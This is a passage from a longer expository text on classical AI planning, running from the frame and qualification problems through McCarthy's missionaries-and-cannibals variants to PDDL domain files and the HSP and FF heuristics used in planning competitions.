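Many logicians also wanted to avoid listing everything an action leaves unchanged, but without giving up proofs about change. Some developed non-monotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion, and tried to state a general rule that properties persist unless there is evidence against it. A well-known counterexample from 1987 is the Yale shooting problem, in which someone loads a gun, waits and then fires it at a victim. The obvious conclusion is that the victim dies, but a simple preference for as little change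 as possible also allows the gun to become unloaded without cause during the wait, so that the victim survives. Each outcome involves one exception to persistence, so the logic gives no reason to prefer the one in which the victim dies.

In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed that classical logic is enough in many cases if the axioms are arranged by property instead of by action. Each changeable property gets one successor state axiom, which gives all the ways in which it can come to hold or cease to hold. For the position of a box, the axiom is that k is at x after an action if and only if

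- the action was pushing k to x, or
- k was already at x, and the action was not pushing k somewhere else.

The words "if and only if" replace the frame axioms. The axiom doesn't mention painting, but it implies that a painted box stays where it was, because painting a box is not pushing it. The model must also state that painting and pushing are different actions. The method assumes that the author has listed every way in which an action can change the property. If the robot can also kick boxes and the author forgets to include kicking, one can prove that a kicked box does not move.

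The table compares the three methods for the domain above, first as it was and then after each of the two additions.

| Domain | Frame axioms | Effects under the STRIPS rule | Successor state axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions, 50 properties | 470 | 30 | 50 |
| 11 actions, 50 properties | 517 | 33 | 50, three of them edited |
| 11 actions, 51 properties | 527 | 34 | 51 |

The 50 successor state axioms contain the same 30 effects as the STRIPS lists, arranged differently. Adding an action is easier in STRIPS because the existing lists don't have to change. Reiter's axioms let a program prove what an action leaves unchanged, but both approaches still need a complete list of effects.

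### Three goals for one set of operators

Researchers at SRI developed STRIPS for Shakey, a real robot they worked on from 1966 to 1972. Shakey was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera that shook when the cart moved, a range finder, touch sensors and a radio link to a large computer. It could roll between rooms and push boxes. In *Shakey the Robot*, Nilsson (1984) describes how carefully the researchers prepared its surroundings. They painted the boxes a uniform red, grey or white, chose floor tiles without visible markings and put a dark moulding along the foot of the walls. They had first used black paint for contrast, but it reflected too little light for the range finder. Red looked dark to the camera and still reflected enough.

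Fikes and Nilsson tested the planner on a corridor with four rooms, three boxes and a light switch high on a wall. They wrote one initial description of about thirty formulas and one set of seven operators: two for going to a place, and one each for pushing an object, going through a door, climbing onto a box, climbing off it and turning on a light. Then they gave STRIPS three goals.

| Goal | Actions in the plan | Computing time |
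|---|---|---|
| Turn on the light switch | 6 | 113 seconds |
| Push the three boxes together | 4 | 66 seconds |
| Go to a certain point in another room | 5 | 123 seconds |

Each goal was a single short formula, and nobody edited the operators between runs, so this is a clear case of retargetability in Wentworth's sense. The STRIPS rule also made the shared model shorter. The seven operators deal with seven kinds of changeable fact, such as which room something is in and whether the robot is on the floor. That makes 49 pairs, of which the operators' lists cover 16. Without the rule, each of the other 33 would have needed at least one frame axiom. The reduction is modest in a world this small and would have been greater in a richer one.

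The plan for the light switch includes an unnecessary climb. The robot goes to a box, climbs onto it, climbs off, pushes it to the switch, climbs back on and turns on the light. Fikes and Nilsson attributed the extra climb to a search that tended to follow one line of possibilities to the end before trying others. A more basic problem, mentioned in a footnote, is that Shakey could not climb boxes or turn on switches. The plan was correct in the model, where giving the robot an ability it lacked took little work.

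Giving Shakey itself a new ability took more work. The full system had eight operators, each standing for a preprogrammed routine that combined simpler movements with perception and error correction. The lists for an operator took a few lines, but they were useful only if somebody had also written a routine that reliably did what the lists described, and the STRIPS rule did not reduce that work.

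### When something changes anyway

In one experiment Nilsson describes, an operator typed an English command to use a particular box to block a particular door. A program translated the command into a formula, and STRIPS used a model of 170 formulas to produce a plan of five actions. Shakey would go to a door, go through it into a second room, go to another door, go through that into a third room, and push the box into place. While Shakey was in the second room, the researchers put another box in front of the door it was heading for.

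No action in the plan had moved that box, so under the STRIPS rule the model still showed the doorway as clear. Shakey recovered because it took a picture before setting off across the room. A vision routine measured the obstacle, added it to the model as a new box and recorded that it was blocking the door. STRIPS had stored the plan in a general form, with variables in place of specific rooms and doors, and the program that supervised its execution found another way to fill them in. Shakey went through a different room, entered the third room by the door it had to block, and could then finish the task.

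But Shakey looked because its designers had marked that one room in the model as having unknown contents. They had marked the others as known, meaning that the robot would never meet a new object there, and the system used these labels to decide when to take pictures. So the designers had decided in advance where the assumption of persistence might fail.

The world after an action hardly ever matched the predicted world exactly, but most of the mismatches made no difference. So for each point in the plan, the supervising program worked out which facts had to be true for the remaining steps to succeed, and checked only those. It could repeat a step that had failed or skip one that good luck had made unnecessary. If none of the remaining steps could work, it called STRIPS for a new plan.

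Sensors can detect a change after it happens, but a planner also needs to predict the changes its actions will cause, and it cannot predict an effect that is missing from an operator's lists. The lists Nilsson prints for Shakey's operators have such a gap. One operator blocks a doorway with a box and another unblocks it. A third pushes a box to any point in a room, but its lists do not mention doorways. If a plan used the third operator to push a box into a doorway, the planner would still treat the doorway as clear and might route the robot through it.

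Other agents and natural events cause a similar problem. Fikes and Nilsson acknowledged in 1993 that STRIPS assumed that only one action could happen at a time, that actions took no time, and that nothing changed except through the planned actions. *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) had already described work in the field as limited to single robots pursuing single goals in static environments, and suggested ways to relax those constraints. A modeller can add a clock, a second robot or a melting block of ice, but must also specify how each one behaves, because the engine automatically handles only what stays the same.

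### Knowing which facts are relevant

Dennett thought that the logicians' difficulty was a small part of a much larger problem, which he introduced with a story about three robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room that also contains a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its actions. The bomb explodes when this robot has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant ones to a list of things to ignore.

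The first robot has the same weakness as a STRIPS operator with a missing effect. Dennett uses the example of a midnight snack to object to STRIPS directly. If he plans to carry a plate of turkey to the table and the action's description mentions only the plate, the turkey stays in the kitchen in the model. The modeller can change the description so that whatever is on the plate moves too, but Dennett expects each repair to create other problems.

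He thinks better information about the world would not be enough. Even if the second robot knew the exact probability of every effect of pulling the wagon, including a 0.997 probability that the bomb would stay on board, it would still have to find that one fact among all the others before the bomb exploded.

Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, asked how a robot's program could determine which of its beliefs to reconsider after an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the question with a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. The robot must update its beliefs about the position of the cup and of any spoon in it, but not about the temperature of the room or the position of the teapot. A robot with few beliefs could check them all each time it moved, but one with as many beliefs as a person could not. Fodor argued that no boundary fixed in advance could safely limit the check to relevant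 beliefs, because anything might turn out to be relevant, as in the testing of scientific theories. He called the problem of when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem".

There are good replies to parts of this argument. Most planners, like STRIPS, reduce the work of updating by never examining the facts that they do not change. A large store of beliefs can also be quick to use. A web search engine can find the pages that mention both bananas and mandolins among billions of others in a fraction of a second, though it cannot work out that mandolins matter to a question about bananas. People cannot be sure that they have missed nothing important either. Dennett himself says that people often overlook flaws in their plans that seem obvious afterwards, and that they make up for it by checking their progress. If rationality only requires doing well with limited time and memory, a robot that sometimes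 stops thinking too soon is no worse than a person.

Fodor answered one form of this reply by arguing that human limits can't justify ignoring most information without an explanation of how to decide what to ignore. The objection has some force, because people usually ignore the right things, and a limit on thinking time does not explain how they do so. But it does not affect the technical frame problem. In 2009 the Stanford Encyclopedia judged that problem "more-or-less solved", since logicians could by then state briefly what an action leaves unchanged and derive the right conclusions. Their solutions take the relevant properties and effects as given.

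Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis, in *The Two Frame Problems*, draw the line in much the same place. In a world that someone has defined exactly, such as a puzzle with blocks, a complete list of effects exists, though it may be expensive to use. In the everyday world they think no complete list is possible, because categories such as "bird" and "cloud" have no exact boundaries. One of their examples, which they owe to Hayes, is a cup on a saucer. Usually the cup rises when someone lifts the saucer, but not if the saucer is tilted too far or a string ties the cup to the table, and nobody can finish the list of exceptions. (Conditions that prevent an action from working are a separate problem with a literature of their own.)

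In practice, whoever writes a planner's domain model decides which effects of an action are relevant. In *Planning Agents*, Pollock objects that this leaves the human operator to do reasoning that an intelligent agent ought to do itself. Striking a match displaces some air, uses up the match and very slightly warms the atmosphere. Feeding a cat makes it a little heavier, which the model can leave out unless the cat is balanced on a board that is about to collapse. Since the right list of effects depends on the problem, Pollock concludes that someone must in effect re-tailor the planner for each problem, and would already need to know the solution to do so.

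Pollock's argument is too strong, because STRIPS achieved three goals with one set of operators. Fikes and Nilsson could describe pushing a box without first solving each problem. They had to foresee the kinds of effect that would matter to any goal in that building, which is easier, especially since they had furnished the building themselves. Pollock's argument is much more convincing for tasks that the modeller did not foresee, because nobody may have had a reason to write down the relevant effect.

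The STRIPS rule saves work only if most actions leave most properties unchanged, and whether they do depends on which properties we count. Fodor made a related point with the "fridgeon", his term for any particle in the universe at a time when his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge therefore changes a property of every particle there is. Logic can express this change in one line, so it doesn't undermine the technical solutions. The difficulty is to explain why position and colour are better properties to put in a model than being a fridgeon. Modellers choose properties to suit the tasks they have in mind, without relying on a general principle. Shakey's model gave the radius of each box but not its weight, because the robot had to steer round boxes and push them but never lift them. For a task that depended on weight, somebody at SRI would have had to notice that the model needed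 a new property and new effects.

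## The missionaries and cannibals puzzle and its variants: stating what could go wrong

The missionaries and cannibals puzzle took up 900 words of GPS's memory that were of no use for any other task. A person who understands the puzzle can answer questions its author never thought of, such as whether everyone can still cross if only one missionary can row. John McCarthy's *Elaboration Tolerance* (2003) lists twenty such changes. McCarthy, who had described the frame problem with Hayes in 1969, wanted to know how much of a formal description someone has to rewrite after a change that takes one English sentence to state. Most of the twenty are small domain changes, and the same change can require little rewriting in one description and a lot in another.

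### Three numbers for one bank

The usual description of the puzzle records how many missionaries, cannibals and boats are on the starting bank. The start is 331 and the goal is 000. If two cannibals cross first, the state becomes 310, and when one of them brings the boat back it becomes 321. McCarthy's *Notes on the Missionaries and Cannibals* (1978) give the number of possible states as 32, which is 4 × 4 × 2. Only 20 of them obey the rule about cannibals, so a program needs no heuristics and can simply try everything. One solution has eleven crossings:

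331 → 310 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000

This description is so convenient largely because Saul Amarel had already simplified the puzzle. In *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (1968), he reformulated it five times, each time making it easier to solve. He began with a version that gave every person a name and a place, and treated loading the boat, crossing and unloading as separate actions. With named people there are at least 128 states. He then proved that if both banks are safe before and after a crossing, the people in the boat are safe too. A program therefore doesn't have to check the boat, and can treat loading, crossing and unloading as one action. Since the rules depend only on numbers, he replaced the names with counts. Since nobody joins or leaves the party, the counts for one bank also give the counts for the other.

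Amarel also noticed that the puzzle works the same way backwards. Subtracting each digit of a state from 331 gives its mirror image, so the mirror image of 110 is 221. In the solution above, the sixth crossing leads from 110 to 221, and the last five crossings carry the same passengers as the first five, in reverse order. A program that knows this needs to find only the first half. (People tend to get stuck at the sixth crossing, according to Amarel, because it takes two people back to the side they came from and looks like a step in the wrong direction.)

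Amarel found these improvements himself, with the aim of eventually designing programs that could choose their own descriptions. Each improvement made the search easier but relies on a fact about this particular puzzle, which makes the description harder to adapt. The three-number description calculates the number of missionaries on the far bank as 3 − m, where m is the number on the near bank. McCarthy points out that this assumes a law of conservation of missionaries, which is part of solving the problem rather than posing it. The formula is wrong if some of the party can wait on an island, or if missionaries can convert cannibals. An irreversible conversion would also break the symmetry between running the puzzle forwards and backwards.

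The exception is a change that somebody planned for. Amarel wrote his rules for any number of pairs and any size of boat, and he printed a solution for five pairs and a boat that holds three. McCarthy originally stated in his list that only four pairs could cross in such a boat. He corrected this in 2003, after Joohyung Lee showed that five can. Lee (2005), in *Automated Reasoning about Actions*, reports that six pairs cannot cross in any number of trips.

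### What the puzzle leaves out

To get from the English text to three numbers, a reader has to exclude many possibilities that the text leaves open. McCarthy (1980), in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, imagines giving the puzzle to a dunce, who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by the bridge. The text doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't exclude one either. If we exclude bridges, the dunce proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When we give up and tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might have a leak or no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy suspects that the only sure way to exclude all this would be to spell out the three-number description in English.

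The dunce's objections to the boat are examples of the qualification problem, since nobody could list everything that might stop a boat from crossing. The standard example is a car that will not start because there is a potato in the tail pipe. Thielscher (1996) explains in *Causality and the Qualification Problem* that the absence of a potato cannot be an ordinary precondition of starting the engine, because then a driver would have to check the tail pipe before every journey. Even that would not be enough, since someone could block the pipe while the driver walked round to the door.

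McCarthy's solution was circumscription, a form of non-monotonic reasoning. It lets a reasoner conclude that the only things of a certain kind are those whose existence follows from the stated facts and common sense. If nothing implies that there is a bridge, the reasoner can conclude that there isn't one. Adding a sentence that mentions a bridge removes that conclusion without requiring any earlier statement to be deleted.

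Applied to every kind of object, this rule would get rid of the oars as well. McCarthy avoids that by stating the common-sense knowledge about boats in a particular form: a boat can cross a river unless something is wrong with it or something else prevents its use. Circumscription then minimizes the things that are wrong. A simplified version of the rule is

boat(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → usable(x),

where Ab(x) means that there is something abnormal about x. A program assumes that Ab is true of as little as possible. If the boat turns out to leak, someone can add that it leaks and that leaking boats are abnormal, and the original rule stays as it was. McCarthy acknowledges that there is a price, which is that "something wrong with the boat" has to be a thing that exists in the theory, like the boat itself. He thought this reasonable, since people do say that besides the leak there is something else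 wrong with a boat, and he challenged anyone to express that sentence in another way.

Some researchers suggested using probabilities instead, because a bridge in the puzzle is merely unlikely. McCarthy answered that readers settle on the normal interpretation before bridges or sea monsters occur to them, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. He accepted that the assumption is weaker outside puzzles. If six real people on a riverbank asked for advice, the absence of a bridge would be a conjecture.

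### The potato and the glue

Assuming as few abnormalities as possible turns out to give wrong answers when one action can prevent another. In Thielscher's example, someone tries to put a potato in the tail pipe and then tries to start the engine. Each action works unless something abnormal prevents it. There are two ways to get by with a single abnormality:

- The potato goes in, and the engine will not start.
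- The potato will not go in, for some unexplained reason, and the engine starts.

Anyone would expect the first outcome, but the logic does not favor it, because neither story contains an abnormality that could be removed. The Yale shooting problem has the same structure, with a gun that unloads itself instead of a potato that will not go in.

The problem can make all of a robot's actions doubtful, not just one prediction. Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* describes a robot that can either stack block A on block B or glue block A to the table. Nothing is wrong at the start, so both actions should be possible. But gluing the block would make it immovable, which is an abnormality. The logic allows the assumption that the block was already immovable, which avoids this abnormality because the robot could not then have glued it. For similar reasons, it allows the assumption that the glue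 or the gripper is faulty. As a result, the robot cannot conclude that any of its actions is possible, even if it does not intend to use the glue. Vladimir Lifschitz discovered this defect in 1987.

Thielscher fixes this by treating "this action is blocked" as a fact that can change over time, like the position of a box. By default it is false at the start, and it stays false unless something causes it to become true. The potato clogs the pipe, which blocks the engine, so the first story is acceptable. In the second story nothing causes the potato to be stuck outside, so that story is not acceptable. A reasoner should therefore assume that abnormalities without a cause do not occur, and accept those that its own actions cause. An earlier proposal was to prefer stories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This handles the potato correctly, but Thielscher argues that it cannot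 deal with actions whose outcome is uncertain, such as parking in a street where someone might be blocking tail pipes.

With this repair, a modeller can keep the rule for starting a car short and add obstacles later. But someone still has to write down that a potato clogs the pipe and that a clogged pipe stops the engine. A planner without these facts will expect the car to start, just as a planner for Shakey would have treated a blocked doorway as clear. Circumscription determines what to conclude when a description doesn't mention something, and it relies on a store of common-sense knowledge that McCarthy expected people to write. (Language models later offered another source.)

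### Elaboration tolerance

McCarthy calls a formal description elaboration tolerant to the extent that it is convenient to modify it to account for new phenomena or changed circumstances. He ranks adding a formula, while leaving the existing ones alone, as the simplest modification. Next is changing the value of a parameter, such as the number of missionaries. Adding an argument to a function or predicate is a bigger change, because every formula that uses it may need editing.

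How much an editor must know about the existing text is a different measure from the rewriting share, and sometimes a better one. Suppose one of the missionaries is Jesus, who can walk on water. One of McCarthy's formulas limits the boat to fewer than three people, and a small edit would stop it from counting Jesus. The rewriting share of this edit is close to zero, but whoever makes it has to find the right formula and understand how it works, which McCarthy describes as "education by brain surgery". Adding several sentences about a bridge would be a longer change, but whoever wrote them would need to know much less about the existing text.

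The table gives five of McCarthy's variants. His own logic is a version of the situation calculus, in which a group crosses from one named place to another unless something is abnormal.

| Added sentence | Change to the three numbers | Change in McCarthy's logic |
|---|---|---|
| There are four missionaries and four cannibals. | Replace 3 with 4 throughout | Replace 3 with 4 where it gives the size of each group |
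| Only one missionary and one cannibal can row. | Add the positions of the two rowers; write a new list of boat loads | Add two formulas |
| There is a bridge. | Add moves that leave the boat where it is | Add formulas about the bridge |
| There is an island. | Add counts for a second place and a third position for the boat; rewrite the moves | Add a place, if crossings already name both ends |
| Three missionaries alone with a cannibal can convert him. | Add a count for the far bank; rewrite the moves and add a new one | Make "missionary" and "cannibal" depend on the situation; add a rule for conversion |

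Only the first of the five variants can be represented easily with the three numbers, and logic has no advantage here. Adding the sentence "there are four missionaries" to a description with three would create a contradiction. People avoid this by treating the original problem as an object and changing a number in it.

The variant in which only two people can row shows the advantage of defaults. In the numerical description, those two are no longer interchangeable with the rest, so a state needs five numbers. The number of states rises from 32 to 72, and the number of possible boat loads from five to seven. The search is still trivial, but somebody has to rewrite the states and moves. In the logical description, one new formula makes a crossing abnormal if nobody in the group can row, and another states that exactly one missionary and one cannibal can row. Both can be added because the original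 rule for crossing already allowed for exceptions.

How much of the model must be rewritten to add an island depends on how the author first described a crossing. If the action names the places of departure and arrival, an island is just another place. But an author who knew there were only two banks might have written a shorter action, "move from b to the opposite bank", and would have to give it a second argument before adding the island. Both forms put the same number of missionaries at risk of being eaten, and nothing in the original puzzle favours the longer one.

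The variant that allows conversion is hard to express in McCarthy's logic because the original puzzle treats being a missionary as permanent. He considered making every property depend on the situation from the start, which would allow conversion, but suspected this would lead to an infinite regress. A logic that made missionaries and cannibals two separate types of object would be even harder to adapt, because the ban on changing from one to the other would then be part of the language.

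McCarthy had no formal description that could accommodate all, or even most, of his variants. They can be stated in English, but only because readers know about rivers, boats and oars. Even then, a sentence may be ambiguous. One variant gives a probability of 1/10 that a cannibal alone in the boat will steal it. McCarthy expects the answer that a plan succeeds with probability 0.9, which assumes one chance of theft. In the eleven-crossing solution a cannibal is alone in the boat four times, so if each occasion carries a separate risk, the probability of success is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

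### Two attempts at the whole list

Lifschitz (2000), in *Missionaries and Cannibals in the Causal Calculator*, formalized ten of the variants, including the rowers, the bridge, the island and conversion. The Texas Action Group's *The Causal Calculator* describes the program as a system for representing common-sense knowledge about actions. A user writes laws about what causes what. The program turns them into one large logical formula that has a solution only if there is a plan of a given length, and passes the formula to a general-purpose solver. According to Lee, who was Lifschitz's student, Lifschitz separated out the part that the ten variants had in common, so that each variant consisted of that part, unaltered, and a few additional statements.

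Gustafsson and Kvarnström (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation*, covered all 19 variants then on McCarthy's list. They organized a logic of time and action the way programmers organize large programs, with classes for boats, places and groups of people, each with its own rules. A new class can inherit the rules of an old one and replace some of them. For the variant in which the boat holds three people, they defined a new class of boats with a variable capacity, which overrides the old limit of two. They could have made the capacity variable from the start, but fixed it at two to test whether they could change it later without editing the original.

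They never had to delete or edit any of the original domain model. Conversion, which had been awkward for McCarthy, took a single rule, because their model counted the people in each group and could move one person from the cannibals' count to the missionaries'. Giving the missionaries and cannibals hats caused more trouble, because it then mattered who was who. They added individual people alongside the counts, and admitted that the result was more complicated than a model that had used individuals throughout.

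Two other parts of the system did change. Gustafsson and Kvarnström wrote the problem instance (who and what there is, and where) from scratch for each variant, reasoning that anyone using the domain would want to do so anyway. They also had to alter the search instructions for four of the variants. The original instructions included sensible advice, such as never leaving the boat empty between the first and last steps, and never letting a step pass without some group changing size. The first is wrong if there is a bridge, and the second is wrong if a cannibal has to row across alone to fetch an oar and come back. As Wentworth's account of heuristics would suggest, a very small change in the environment made the advice wrong.

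The system found plans for 17 variants. The other two, one with four pairs and one with missionaries who cannot row, have no solution, although the system could not prove this. The table gives times in seconds from Gustafsson and Kvarnström's comparison. The two systems ran on different machines, so the times are mainly comparable within a column, and even those differences can depend on details such as the order of the object declarations.

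| Variant | Gustafsson and Kvarnström | Lifschitz |
|---|---|---|
| Original puzzle | 1.5 | 17.6 |
| Bridge | 1.6 | 2 |
| Only two can row | 5.2 | 273 |
| Biggest cannibal needs the boat to himself | 11.3 | 9,746 |
| Island, with four pairs | 165.5 | 1,894 |

To add the island, Gustafsson and Kvarnström wrote one new line and changed the number of people, but the search took about a hundred times as long as it did for the original puzzle.

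### Variants that the designers had not seen

Both teams had read McCarthy's list before they started. The part that ten variants share can be identified only by comparing them. Fixing the boat's capacity on purpose was a fair test of whether overriding works, but Gustafsson and Kvarnström already knew which question they would have to answer. *Describing Actions*, a tutorial for the Causal Calculator, quotes McCarthy's definition and presents the language as intended to meet it. The score of 19 out of 19 therefore shows that one model can be extended to cover a long list of known changes without anyone editing it, but it is weak evidence about changes nobody has thought of yet.

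Lee provides a better test with a variant that is not on McCarthy's list, adding a second boat that holds one person. Lee found this harder to formalize than the original puzzle, though it sounds easier than converting cannibals. Suppose there is one cannibal on the left bank. With a single boat, a program can rule out a crossing by two cannibals because it would leave −1 of them behind. With two boats, another cannibal might arrive at the same moment, bringing the total to zero, and the program would accept the impossible crossing. It would also miss cannibals outnumbering the missionaries during a crossing if another missionary arrived in time to correct the count. The original model excluded these cases by accident, because only one thing could happen at a time.

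To close the loopholes, Lee added a new quantity, the number of people leaving a place, and rules about who stays behind. The 2000 version of the Causal Calculator could not represent two simultaneous actions that both changed the number of people on a bank, so Lee extended the language for writing domain models to add up their effects. Extra statements in the domain model would not have been enough. The extension also improved some of the old variants. For example, missionaries could now convert a cannibal while the boat was crossing, which shortened the plan from ten steps to nine.

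Lee's domain model also shows how much preparation additive changes can require. Nearly every law in it ends with an exception, such as "unless ab10", so that a later statement can switch the law off. To let the boat carry three people, one adds a statement that exception 10 applies and another that the capacity is three. This leaves the old text unchanged, so it is less intrusive than McCarthy's "brain surgery", but whoever writes the new statements still has to know that exception 10 controls the boat. Overriding a rule in an object-oriented model requires the same kind of knowledge.

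In April 2003 McCarthy added his twentieth variant, in which a person who has rowed twice is too tired to row again. Gustafsson and Kvarnström formalized 19 variants, but not this one. Their basic model counts people in groups and does not record who is rowing, so it would have to represent individuals, count each person's crossings and include a rule about tiredness. The modeller could probably add all of this without deleting any existing lines, but would also have to decide whether two people who share the boat both get tired, which McCarthy does not specify.

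## Planners that read a standard language: the planning competitions

GPS never had a way to write down a task without knowing which program would solve it. The organisers of the first planning competition needed one in 1998, so their committee, chaired by Drew McDermott of Yale, designed PDDL. The manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), explains that the language should express only the "physics" of a domain, meaning its predicates, its possible actions and their effects. PDDL contains no advice about which action to use for which goal. Most planners of the time needed such advice, and the committee admitted that leaving it out gave the notation an "almost perverse aura of neutrality". In GPS's terms, a PDDL file is a task environment without the list of differences or the table of connections.

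The contest became the International Planning Competition, and its classical track still uses PDDL. The competition provides the best evidence from classical AI that a search engine can stay fixed while the world model changes, because the people who write the engines are mostly not the ones who write the models.

### Two files

A planner reads a domain file and a problem file. The domain file lists the types of object, the predicates that can be true of them and the templates for actions. For the delivery service with one van and three places, it could look like this:

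```
(define (domain delivery)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types place thing - object
          van parcel - thing)
  (:predicates (at ?t - thing ?p - place)
               (in ?c - parcel ?v - van)
               (road ?p ?q - place))
  (:action drive
    :parameters (?v - van ?p ?q - place)
    :precondition (and (at ?v ?p) (road ?p ?q))
    :effect (and (not (at ?v ?p)) (at ?v ?q)))
  (:action load
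    :parameters (?c - parcel ?v - van ?p - place)
    :precondition (and (at ?v ?p) (at ?c ?p))
    :effect (and (not (at ?c ?p)) (in ?c ?v)))
  (:action unload
    :parameters (?c - parcel ?v - van ?p - place)
    :precondition (and (at ?v ?p) (in ?c ?v))
    :effect (and (not (in ?c ?v)) (at ?c ?p))))
```

Words that begin with a question mark are variables. An effect with "not" removes a fact, as a delete list does, and under the STRIPS rule anything the effects don't mention stays the same. A parcel in the van has no position of its own until someone unloads it, so *drive* doesn't need to mention parcels. The manual's first example handles a similar case differently, with a general effect that moves everything inside a briefcase when the briefcase moves. The same kind of effect would move the turkey along with the plate in Dennett's example.

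The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The planner treats any fact missing from the initial state as false.

```
(define (problem delivery-1)
  (:domain delivery)
  (:objects van1 - van
            parcel1 - parcel
            depot shop house - place)
  (:init (at van1 depot) (at parcel1 shop)
         (road depot shop) (road shop depot)
         (road shop house) (road house shop))
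  (:goal (at parcel1 house)))
```

To have the parcel brought to the depot instead, we copy this file and replace its last line:

```
  (:goal (at parcel1 depot)))
```

That is one line out of 28. The logistics domain in the documentation of PDDL4J, a library of planning software, is a full-sized example that also has aeroplanes and cities. In its sample problem, two packages at Heathrow must reach two different addresses in Paris, and swapping the addresses also changes one line. Adding fuel to the delivery service, by contrast, takes about a dozen lines across the two files, for the fuel levels, the new version of *drive* and a refuelling action.

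Even a completely new domain is tiny next to the engine. The domain file above has about 700 characters. *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) reports that the source code of the competing planners ranged from 4 megabytes to 3.1 gigabytes. The rewriting share of this file would therefore be about 0.02 per cent for the smallest planner, compared with 16 and 31 per cent for GPS's two task environments. Much of the fall comes from the growth of the engines, and competition domains are longer than this one. More importantly, someone can write a working PDDL model without knowing how any planner works inside, whereas Newell's plan for trigonometry depended on such knowledge at every step.

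### A heuristic for an unfamiliar domain

The files contain no advice, so the engine has to work out which actions look promising. Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner's Heuristic Search Planner (HSP), which took part in the 1998 competition, did this by considering an easier version of the task in which actions never delete facts, so no action can undo the work of another. In this relaxed task, a van that has driven from the depot to the shop is at both places. HSP used the number of actions needed to solve the relaxed task to estimate the distance to the goal in the real one. This is the kind of general method for producing heuristics that Wentworth had in mind.

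Finding the shortest plan for the relaxed task is itself NP-hard, so HSP only approximates it. It gives every fact *f* a weight. The weight is 0 if *f* is already true, and otherwise

w(f) = 1 + min Σ w(p),

where the sum is over the preconditions *p* of an action that adds *f*, and the minimum is over all such actions. The estimate for a state is the sum of the weights of the goals. With the van at the depot, the parcel at the shop and the house as the destination, the weights are:

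| Fact | Cheapest way to achieve it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Van at depot; parcel at shop | Already true | 0 |
| Van at shop | Drive from depot | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Van at house | Drive from shop | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Parcel in van | Load at shop | 1 + (1 + 0) = 2 |
| Parcel at house | Unload at house | 1 + (2 + 2) = 5 |

HSP estimates five actions, but the shortest plan has four. Unloading at the house requires the van to be there and the parcel to be in it. HSP counts the actions needed for each condition separately, so it counts the drive to the shop twice.

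*The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011; first published in 2001) describes a planner that removes this double counting. FF, short for Fast-Forward, expands the relaxed task in layers. The first layer holds the facts that are true now, the next adds every fact that one round of actions could produce, and so on until all the goals appear. FF then works backwards from the goals, picks an action for each fact required, and counts the actions. Because actions in the relaxed task cannot interfere with each other, FF never has to revise a choice, and the time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the task. For the parcel, FF picks four actions (two drives, one loading and one unloading), which gives the correct estimate of 4.

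FF repeats this calculation for each state it considers. When the van arrives at the shop, the estimate is 3, and the van can do three things next:

| Next action | Relaxed plan from there | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Load the parcel | Drive to house, unload | 2 |
| Drive to the house | Drive to shop, load, unload at house | 3 |
| Drive back to the depot | Drive to shop, load, drive to house, unload | 4 |

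FF therefore loads the parcel. In the second row, the relaxed plan leaves out the drive back to the house because the van never left the house in the relaxed task. If the goal changes to having the parcel at the depot, the initial estimate is 3 for the same reason, although the shortest plan takes 4 actions.

The fuel version of the domain shows how an engine can cope with an estimate that misses the main difficulty. The van starts with one unit of fuel and needs two. In the relaxed task, driving does not use up fuel, so FF again estimates 4, and refuelling does not lower the estimate. But in the real task, driving to the shop empties the tank, and from that state even the relaxed task has no solution. FF rejects that state and keeps searching from the starting point. It finds that refuelling and then driving lowers the estimate to 3, so it moves to that state and continues from there. FF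 never backtracks from such a move, so it is fast but can get stuck. If it does, it starts again with a slower search that considers every possibility.

Planning is PSPACE-complete, so complexity theorists do not expect any method to be efficient on every task. FF is fast because the usual benchmarks are easier than the hardest tasks the language can express. Hoffmann and Nebel observed that in almost all of these benchmarks, a program could in principle find a plan, though not necessarily the shortest, in polynomial time. They also developed FF by watching how it performed on eight familiar domains, including logistics, and acknowledged that this biased FF towards those domains.

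### Old engines on later domains

Domains from later competitions test whether FF suits only the domains its developers had used. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) collected 29 successful planners from 25 years of competitions and ran them on 42 domains, with 30 minutes for each task. They made tasks in the older domains harder where necessary to challenge modern planners. The table compares FF with Levitron, the 2023 planner that solved the most tasks overall.

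| Domains first used in | Tasks solved by FF (2000) | Tasks solved by Levitron (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 and 2000 | 130 | 167 |
| 2002 to 2006 | 172 | 273 |
| 2008 and 2011 | 167 | 289 |
| 2014 and 2018 | 68 | 224 |
| Total | 537 | 953 |

FF solved 407 tasks in domains that joined the competition after 2000. Lequen and colleagues had to change the code of many old planners to make it compile, and they added a program that translates newer features of PDDL into simpler ones, but nobody gave FF any advice about the domains. FF solved 78 per cent as many tasks as Levitron in the oldest domains, but only 30 per cent as many in the newest. Progress has not been uniform. On Scanalyzer, a domain from 2008, almost no planner solved more than 20 tasks, but System R, from 2000, solved all 30.

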